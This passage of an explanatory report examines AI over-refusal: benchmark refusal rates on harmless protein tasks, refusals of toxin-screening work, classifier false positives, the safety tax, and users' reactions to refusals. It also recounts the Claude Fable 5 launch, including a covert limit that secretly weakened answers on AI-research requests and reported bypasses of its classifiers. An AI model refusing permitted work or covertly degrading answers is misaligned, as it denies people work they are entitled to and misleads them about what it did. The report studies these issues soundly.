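Classifiers that guard only against the worst dangers affect even fewer people. The early Anthropic version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned it as a two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A check that takes very little computing monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a more thorough classifier. The system uses both scores to determine whether to block.

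In a trial on a month of real traffic, from December 2025, the new system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, or one in 2,000. That figure includes any real attacks, so the false positive rate can be no higher. The system needed 3.5 per cent of the computing that the older design had used, which would make its overhead less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to run the model. It also gave better protection. In about 1,700 hours of testing, testers found only one serious way through, and they found fewer weaknesses per attempt than in any of the earlier designs.

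The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most people never ask about anything close to these, so an average over all users doesn't show how the safeguards affect those who do. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their internal check, which takes little compute, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a conventional classifier did.

### Why biologists fare worse

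Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, looked at biologists' requests. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in each set involve the same kind of work on different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one from the toxins and organisms under the strictest controls. In May 2026 they ran every task five times on each of 19 models. They also wrote 15 openly harmful requests, which any well-designed model should refuse. The table shows refusal rates for a selection of the models.

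| Model | Human proteins | Most dangerous proteins | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless tasks as Opus 4.6. Biologists lost a good deal of help with harmless work, and the test recorded no improvement in detection because Opus 4.6 already refused every task in the most dangerous group. Grok 4.20 separated the groups far better, stopping the openly harmful requests without refusing most of the harmless ones. The claim that safeguards needlessly hold users back therefore looks strong here.

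In Anthropic's defence, a wide safety margin might stop an attacker who disguises a dangerous protein as a harmless one, which Weidener and colleagues didn't test. The right score for the most dangerous proteins is also unclear, because those tasks came with a legitimate research purpose, and somebody has to design treatments for toxins. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals came with the same standard reason, which suggests a filter in front of the model rather than a judgement about each case. The figures therefore describe the service a biologist pays for, and don't show how the model alone would have behaved.

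Refusals are also more disruptive in automated work. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do that part by hand. But when a model is running a chain of steps, from predicting a protein's structure to testing a design in simulation, one refusal can stop the whole chain.

Safeguards can block even work meant to prevent biological attacks. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models had to screen 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18 and 71, respectively. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, assessed all 200. Each refusal left a sequence unassessed, so in this setting the refusals weakened a safety measure.

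### How developers can block less

OpenAI's "safe-completions" move the judgement from the request to the answer. Yuan and colleagues first train the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests something else. They then reward each answer by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

With invented scores for helpfulness and safety, a thorough but clearly dangerous answer might earn 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a useful overview that leaves out the dangerous detail 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore does best by helping as much as the rules permit. Under the new policy, for example, it can describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but it still refuses a user who says they want to do harm.

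Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in the method of safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe completions was more helpful, safer on dual-use requests, and about as safe on the rest. This is strong evidence that part of the older trade-off came from a crude training method, though OpenAI was testing its own product.

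Still, a safe answer can leave a professional without what they need. When asked the technical version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers and recommended the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data. A licensed pyrotechnician would have got more from o3. Models also still refuse outright. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and got partial answers only 4 per cent of the time. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes up OpenAI's idea with a method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive but deliberately doesn't change which requests the model refuses. This improves the experience of being refused but doesn't reduce the number of mistaken refusals.

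Another approach is to improve the reasoning that precedes the answer, which should help a model distinguish killing weeds from murder. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that the reasoning of four open-weight reasoning models was often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. The models rarely explored a harmful line of thought, even when the prompt was harmful, but when they did, the answer tended to be harmful too.

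Kim and Kumar's remedy is to reward the reasoning and the answer separately. When a request is harmful, the reasoning earns more for following the harmful idea, up to a cap, and the answer earns more for being safe. When a request is harmless, the model earns a reward for being helpful. The rewards compete, so the model has to learn to think a dangerous idea through and then give a safe answer. Kim and Kumar expect this practice to help it tell dangerous requests from ones that only look dangerous.

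They scored models on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts. Their model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for one trained with a single reward for the final answer. The gain is modest, and the research model has only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in its network), far fewer than commercial systems. A company that used the method would also have to keep the reasoning private, since it may contain the material that the answer leaves out.

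Trusted access can lower the share of dangerous sessions by vetting users. If only one session in a million among vetted users were dangerous, the classifier in the worked example would block about 10,100 harmless sessions for every dangerous one. Its flags would not be justified even if *H* were 10,000*B*, and the company would do better to switch it off for those users. This depends on the vetting, because a stolen account or a skilled employee who turns to crime raises both the probability of danger and the harm. Vetting also does nothing for students or independent researchers without an institution to vouch for them, or for the many people with harmless questions who won't hand over identity documents.

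### Does safety training make a model less able?

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax as a change in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a fall from 80 to 77 is a tax of three points. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning alone, and counts no tax where reasoning stays level or improves. The choice of which earlier model to compare against matters, because a comparison with the base model would not isolate the effect of the refusals.

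*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues. OpenAI ran into the problem a year later, when training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human ratings lowered its scores on some public benchmarks. OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing some of the original pretraining text back into the training. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains the purpose of this step.

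Users gained far more than they lost when OpenAI used alignment training to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Alignment had made up for the difference in size. But most of this training taught the model to do what people asked, so the result is little evidence of what users lose when a model is taught to refuse.

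Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss of capability more directly and found that it was large. They further trained an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safety examples. In one version, each example consisted of a harmful question, a short stock thought and a flat refusal. The share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully fell from 60.4 to 0.8 per cent, but its average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent, which was lower than the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason.

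When the safety examples contained long, careful reasoning, the average score fell only to 56.3 per cent, but the model remained much less safe and still gave harmful answers to 30.8 per cent of the harmful questions. These results are the best support in the research for the complaint that safety makes models stupid. Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off looked unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate step.

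Their other results make a fixed trade-off between safety and ability less plausible. On the science test, the examples with careful reasoning lowered a second model's score by only one point, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. A third model lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the second model lost so little because the examples came from a closely related model and so resembled its own reasoning.

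*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. It traces part of the loss to training on text the model did not write. Imitating someone else's whole answer shifts the model's general habits of reasoning, although only a few words decide whether the answer is safe. The proposed method has the model write its own answers and concentrates the corrections on those few words, which improves the balance between safety and reasoning. Another remedy is to freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training.

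Training a model on 1,000 stock refusals with no mathematics mixed in probably also teaches it to stop thinking early, whatever the subject. Commercial developers don't have to train that way. DeepSeek, for example, used one stage of training to try to make its R1 model both less harmful and better at reasoning.

Surveys of this research have become more hopeful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defined the safety tax as an inevitable loss. It cited earlier findings that training on human feedback had made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that a slight loss remained after the known remedies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together.

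Some recent safety methods barely reduce capability. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic text about alignment to the pretraining data and saw only a marginal effect on general ability. Kim and Kumar's model did better on general tasks than the versions they trained with other rewards. *Alignment Pretraining* also argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods with little effect on performance. If so, companies have the least reason to use the methods with the largest reported losses, and those losses overstate how much capability customers lose.

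### Weaker, more cautious or just cheaper

A model that declines some questions can look less able than it is. If it refuses five questions on a 100-question chemistry test, its score may fall by five points even though it could have answered all five. Testers can avoid this confusion by counting refusals separately and comparing the remaining answers. A chemist who needed those five answers goes without them whether the model refused or had lost the ability to answer. But a more accurate classifier can restore a blocked answer, whereas a model that has lost ability needs retraining.

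A classifier outside the model doesn't change its weights, so the ability is still there when the company removes the block. Anthropic relied on this when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two forms of one model. A fallback makes it harder to tell a blocked ability from a lost one, because the user gets a weaker model's answer even though the main model is as capable as ever.

Companies also make changes that have nothing to do with safety. Large models are expensive to run, and a provider can save money by shortening the model's reasoning, storing its weights less precisely, sending questions that look easy to a smaller model, or tightening usage limits. Customers notice that the answers have got worse but can't see why, and some blame safety measures.

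The kinds of answers that get worse suggest the cause of the decline. If a new safeguard is responsible, answers should get worse mainly on sensitive subjects and in innocent requests that resemble them. A cut in computing power should show up in long calculations and large programming jobs, which safety filters should not affect. The surest check is to put the same questions to a model at regular intervals, as Dai and colleagues did for refusals. If the questions covered ordinary mathematics and programming as well as sensitive topics, researchers could distinguish a loss of ability from an increase in caution.

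## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was released with strict safeguards?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within four days, security researchers had found that it would not help with routine defensive work, AI researchers had learned that it would secretly give them weaker answers, and the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw it because officials did not trust the safeguards. The model returned in July, and Anthropic has loosened the safeguards several times since. According to Anthropic's figures, they now interrupt people far less often, although they still block much professional biology and security work.

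### Why Anthropic started strict

Since April, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, to a small group of organisations. It said at the time that it hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once it could reliably prevent misuse. In June it released Fable 5 to everyone. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the security teams and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing, its scheme for protecting critical software.

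Fable's safety classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Users were notified whenever a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In its launch post, Anthropic argued that the new model could give attackers help they could not find elsewhere, and that much advanced work can be used for both good and harm. It also expected criminals who could profit from cyberattacks to try hard to get past the classifiers, so it made the classifiers broad.

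The limits on biology were the broadest. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus, so Fable routed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8.

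Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later estimated that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Launching with a crude classifier gave programmers the new model sooner. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, so they were no worse off than before the release, but they were paying for a product whose best abilities they could not use.

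Anthropic's launch post called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and predicted that they would frustrate some users. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, also thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

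Anthropic also reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average covers all customers, and the rate for specialists could be much higher. If biologists accounted for 1 per cent of sessions and every one of theirs triggered a fallback, they would add only one percentage point to the total. The figure is also not a false-positive rate, because it includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, and it counts a session only once however many requests were blocked in it.

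Customers also gave up some privacy. Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on the new models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. It promised not to train on the data, but the rule applied even to customers who never asked about a virus or a security flaw.

### Complaints from security researchers and biologists

Security researchers complained almost immediately. Matt Suiche, of the AI security start-up Tolmo, told TechCrunch that a request to "write secure code" was enough to get a user downgraded, AIChief reported. Suiche guessed that the filter worked largely by keyword. If so, it downgraded programmers for trying to make their software safe.

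Varin Khera, co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, told SecurityWeek that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often in the company's tests than Anthropic's 5 per cent average. The terms that triggered them included "CVE", the label for an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Khera was describing only security work, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's average, but they are a better guide for security teams, which may need help most urgently just after someone discovers a flaw.

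Suiche nevertheless found the strictness understandable at such an early stage and expected Anthropic to adjust it. There is a good argument for starting strict and loosening later. A company can relax limits that annoy its customers once it has studied real traffic, but if it blocks too little, it may learn of its mistake from a successful attack. The argument is weaker for defenders than for most customers, though, because a flaw they fail to fix endangers everyone who uses the software. Mythos 5 was supposed to meet their needs, but at launch only a small group could use it.

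In biology, the best evidence for the complaint comes from Anthropic, which acknowledged in August that it had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. A safeguard designed to stop people from making biological weapons could therefore block someone trying to understand a blood test. Anthropic accepted such mistakes because it thought a single serious misuse could be catastrophic.

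### The limit that users could not see

Fable had another restriction, which Anthropic disclosed only in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable would give deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, to requests about building cutting-edge AI, such as the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic's methods included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. According to a passage of the card quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than one in a thousand organisations.

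Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that a technical limit would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break those terms. It waited until after the protests to explain why it had hidden the limit, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that a robust one takes time to build. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, which the company said let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

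The critics otherwise had little in common. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the move greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought it would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Goldman found that AI safety experts who usually sided with Anthropic also objected. The Batch reported in *Behold Mythos!* that the technology blogger Robert Scoble had never seen the AI community so angry about a major release.

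By 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic had backed down. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in cybersecurity and biology. The limit remained, and it probably affected more people than before, since Anthropic had said that invisible safeguards could be narrower and now warned of more false positives.

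The change dealt with the objection to secrecy. Customers who see a notice can rephrase the request, complain or use another model. If an answer is weakened without notice, they may waste days looking for a mistake in their own work, and a researcher may publish a comparison of models without realising that Anthropic had weakened one of them. Secrecy also makes the safeguard harder to correct, because people can't report false positives they don't notice.

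The notices did not satisfy people who objected to the restraint itself. Willison welcomed them but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The Batch compared the limit to Microsoft banning developers from using Windows to write programs that compete with its own. The comparison holds only if a more powerful AI model is no more dangerous than a rival word processor, which Anthropic would dispute.

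Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made the stronger point that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. If rapid progress in AI is the danger, Anthropic's progress is part of it. The company could answer that it is more careful than its rivals, but customers would have to trust the business that gains most from the limit. Of all Fable's safeguards, this one best supports the claim that safety is a pretext.

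### The government forces a withdrawal

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

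The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. CyberScoop reported that researchers claimed to have bypassed Fable's safeguards, and that officials concluded America's adversaries could do so too.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger, saying that other public models could already do what the researchers had got Fable to do. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models had reproduced the results. This is the weaker form of the harm claim, which Anthropic's critics often use against the kind of broad safeguards the company had just defended. But Anthropic applied the argument only to this one finding, and still held that the unrestricted model was unusually dangerous.

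Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if every company had to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is a serious one because no developer has yet shown that its safeguards cannot be bypassed.

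In the same week, users complained that the model's safeguards were too strict and officials complained that they were too weak. Anthropic cited the users' complaint in response to the officials', writing that its safeguards were so strong that many users thought them overly broad. But a classifier can block many harmless requests, as users had found, and still miss many dangerous ones, as officials feared, so both groups could have been right.

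Security officials judge a safeguard by what a determined, well-funded attacker could do, whereas customers judge it by what happens to their ordinary requests. Anthropic had fairly good evidence that the safeguards could withstand attackers. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way to defeat them and had not found one, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress in a short test. Anthropic reports that Commerce Department testers later examined both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

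The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable returned on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the relationship between the government and Anthropic a fragile truce.

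The agreement made Fable less convenient to use. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to deal with the reported weakness, and admitted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. it-daily described one case in which Fable would not look for unused lines in a program without switching to Opus. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could also trigger a block or a fallback, even though "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust, one of the languages affected. If Anthropic was right that the original weakness gave attackers almost nothing, the new classifier considerably inconvenienced programmers while adding very little protection.

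There was no agreed way to judge how serious such a weakness was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposed scale rates a discovery first by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. It also covers how many kinds of attack the discovery helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people could find it. A scale like this might have shown whether officials and Anthropic disagreed about the facts, though officials would still have had to decide how much risk to accept.

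### Did the false positives fall?

Anthropic had promised to loosen the safeguards after launch, and according to its own figures, it did. The table shows the main changes from July onwards. "Penetration testing" means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses, usually with the owner's permission, and an "exploit" is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

| Change | Reported effect | Still blocked or redirected |
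|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | Cybersecurity classifiers expected to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's | Penetration testing, writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws |
| Fable 5 update, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code than Fable 5 | Penetration testing, writing exploits, scanning compiled programs, life-science research |
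| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Penetration testing, writing exploits, most biology research |

These reductions have different causes. Opus 5 could have lighter safeguards partly because it was less dangerous. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that Anthropic deliberately avoided training the model on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was far behind at exploiting them. It also offered nearly the same general ability as Fable at half the price, and it did not require customers' data to be stored. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, in The Batch, judged that Opus 5 addressed many of the complaints about Fable. Customers with those complaints could switch to Opus 5, but Fable's own classifiers were no more accurate than before.

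The August update improved the biology classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should block, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. Fable could now answer many more questions about symptoms, test results and school biology, and help doctors and nurses with clinical work. But Anthropic still said the model was not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

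Fable 5.1 combined more accurate classifiers with a change of policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the improvement to the decision to let people use the model to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Anthropic had previously blocked requests to find flaws on purpose. Allowing them helps defenders, but it doesn't make the classifiers better at telling defenders from attackers. The new model was also better at cybersecurity, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, and Fable 5.1's classifiers still intervened more often than those on Opus 5.

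Fable 5.2 reduced blocks further. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent in early testing. Two cuts of 60 per cent would leave 16 cybersecurity blocks for every 100 on Fable 5. In biology, a cut of 85 per cent followed by one of 40 per cent would leave 9. These totals are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and sometimes counted different things. Blocks can also fall because frustrated specialists have stopped asking.

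All these figures come from Anthropic, which wants to sell the model, but they fit the exceptions it describes. The company also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those on 5.1, which outside testers had examined before release and in which Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical weakness. If the protection is as good, many of the harmless requests that Fable blocked in June did not need to be blocked for safety, and the critics were right about those. Their argument is weaker if they thought Anthropic could have allowed all of those requests in June, because it had not yet built the classifiers that made this possible. At that time, it had to choose between a crude safeguard, a later release and a greater risk.

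The main remedy for professionals has been trusted access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos through two recently expanded verification schemes. Organisations that Anthropic turns down, or that don't apply, still get an answer from an Opus model when Fable's classifiers stop their work.

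## How do users react when a model refuses or becomes more cautious?

The customers who complained about Fable 5 were right about many of its refusals, but displeasure is not a reliable sign that a safeguard is mistaken. In experiments, people disliked refusals even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, and they were more satisfied with a false answer than with no answer. How a model refuses also greatly affects how users react.

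### Five responses to the same request

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans each put eight requests to chatbots, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Every request was worded neutrally but came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone who wanted material to offend a particular group. Each participant played both innocent and malicious parts, in random order.

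The researchers had prepared five kinds of response. One was a full answer, and two were flat refusals, one with a reason and one without. A redirection declined the request but offered something safer on a related topic. A partial answer gave only general information, with no detail a person could act on, and didn't mention that anything had been left out. Each participant got full answers to half the requests and some form of refusal to the rest, so the chatbot sometimes refused the innocent request and answered the malicious one.

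Participants preferred full answers whatever their motive. They reacted worst to flat refusals, and partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half. Explanations and redirections fell between the two. An earlier experiment, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, also found that the style of a denial affected how people judged it.

Participants playing malicious users reacted more negatively to justified refusals than participants playing innocent users did to mistaken ones. A company that loosened whichever safeguards annoyed people most might therefore start with the ones that were working. In terms of the earlier worked example, satisfaction measures *B*, the benefit to the user, but gives no information about *H*, the harm to anyone else.

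This doesn't mean people want chatbots to help criminals. Zheng and colleagues couldn't check that participants stayed in character, and they had screened every response participants rated to make sure it was harmless. Most Americans in YouGov's poll would forbid instructions for making weapons.

The success of partial answers also calls for caution. Zheng and colleagues designed them to create "an illusion of compliance", so participants may have liked them partly because they didn't notice the refusal. Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 also gave people weaker answers without their knowledge, and they were furious when they found out. An experiment can't measure that reaction if participants never find out. Redirections declined more openly, and participants liked them less.

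### Preferring a wrong answer to none

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with false answers. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions with a chatbot's responses. One group saw equal numbers of true and false answers. For the other four groups, the researchers replaced two or four of the answers with refusals, with or without a reason. The reasons concerned missing or conflicting information, so the study did not test safety refusals.

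Participants found true answers most satisfying, then false answers, then refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones (about 3.1 out of 5 versus 3.9, as implied by the reported averages), but they didn't know for certain which were false. Someone who half-believes an answer may reasonably find it more satisfying than a refusal, though this preference is still a problem if people act on the answer.

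Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. When two of 18 responses were refusals, explaining them raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. If safety refusals work the same way, a biologist whose requests a model refuses all day needs fewer mistaken refusals, because better wording will do little to help.

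Participants' overall opinion of the chatbot hardly depended on whether it refused. The exception was people who strongly disliked uncertainty, who preferred the version that always answered and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Refusing also didn't make participants trust the chatbot more, since they rated its remaining answers as no more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused. A developer that makes a model more cautious may therefore annoy users without gaining their trust.

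### How people vote and when they leave

In both experiments, the researchers chose the questions. Pasch (2025) studied requests that users came up with themselves in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. The data were 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, such as having no access to today's gold price. The classifier also identified answers that included a warning but still attempted the task.

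| Type of response | Comparisons won, % | Won against an ordinary answer, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 | no figure |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38 | 27 |
| Answer with a technical warning | 30 | 25 |
| Technical refusal | 16 | 13 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 | 4 |

Many of the ethical refusals were probably mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, did not flag 70 per cent of the refused prompts, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals did somewhat better with voters when the tool had flagged the prompt, but still won only 11 per cent of the time. Longer refusals did better than short ones, which fits the finding that flat refusals annoy people most.

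Chatbot Arena probably exaggerates how much users dislike refusals. Its visitors are self-selected, and they can see the other model's answer next to a refusal, which people using a single chatbot usually can't. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, when refusals of harmless requests were more common.

Voting takes almost no effort, so votes don't show whether refusals also drive people away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tested this using old conversation logs. Models generate text partly at random, so the same request can get an answer one day and a refusal the next, as Jordan found. Kireyev compared people who had sent nearly identical risky requests to see whether those who were refused were less likely to send another message.

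In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough results, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them refusals seemed to make another message more likely. Kireyev attributed this to persistent users trying the refused request again.

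The method relies on the requests being alike in every way that matters, and the matching could miss a disguised jailbreak. It also measures only whether users continued a conversation. Users who leave may come back later, and if their request was dangerous, the developer may have wanted them to leave.

### Refusals that moralise

Chatbot Arena voters penalised ethical refusals far more than technical ones, even when each was up against an ordinary answer. One likely reason is that an ethical refusal can imply something about the user, while a technical one describes the machine's limits. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots' refusals begin apologetically but go on to advise users about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

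Newer models have mostly stopped apologising when they refuse. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, but by early 2026 the share was between 0 and 4 per cent. Across the 16 models they tested, 70 per cent of refusals gave an ethical reason, 6 per cent cited the company's rules, and 39 per cent offered some safer information or assistance. All the requests in that study were harmful, and a stern tone suits such requests better than it suits a novelist's request for help with a stabbing scene.

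Neither study measured how users felt about the tone. The votes can't show this either, since people may resent ethical refusals simply because the model could have answered and didn't.

Tone matters most when the user is in distress. Li and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of refusals on suicide and self-harm expressed disapproval of the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself harm someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for emotional support, and quotes users who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". These users' descriptions don't show how often such harm occurs. But the earlier worked example left it out by treating a blocked request as worth nothing, when a badly worded refusal could leave a person in crisis worse off.

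### The urge to resist a restriction

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who believe they are free to do something feel an urge to recover that freedom when it is threatened or removed. Brehm called this urge *psychological reactance*. According to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, reactance can make people want the restricted thing more, attempt it anyway or refuse to do what they are told.

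If a user hardly cared about an answer but reworded the question five times after a refusal, that would fit reactance theory. So would users' anger when a company makes a model they already use more restrictive, because they have lost something they thought was theirs. But a user who badly needs the answer would also keep rewording the question, so rewording alone doesn't prove reactance.

No published study appears to have measured reactance to AI refusals, so the nearest evidence concerns other kinds of interference. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants told a chatbot about a plan that went against recommended behaviour, such as choosing a salty meal despite dietary advice. Blunt advice provoked more reactance than polite advice. Oh, Nah and Yang surveyed 297 people for *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions* and found more reactance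 among those who thought the AI applications they used were more autonomous.

Studies disagree on whether explanations reduce reactance. *Don’t touch that dial*, a study of thermostats that change their own settings, cites an experiment in which a voice-controlled television's mistakes caused less reactance when it showed how it had misheard the user. But *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions* found that explanations made no overall difference. The type of application mattered more. Social media filters provoked more reactance than average, and navigation advice provoked less.

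If the theory applies to refusals, users' anger is weak evidence about whether a limit is justified. *Don't touch that dial* notes that legitimate demands can provoke reactance too, although illegitimate ones seem to provoke a stronger immediate response. A company shouldn't use the theory to dismiss its critics, because a security researcher who can't get help with a routine repair has lost working time whether or not reactance explains their anger.

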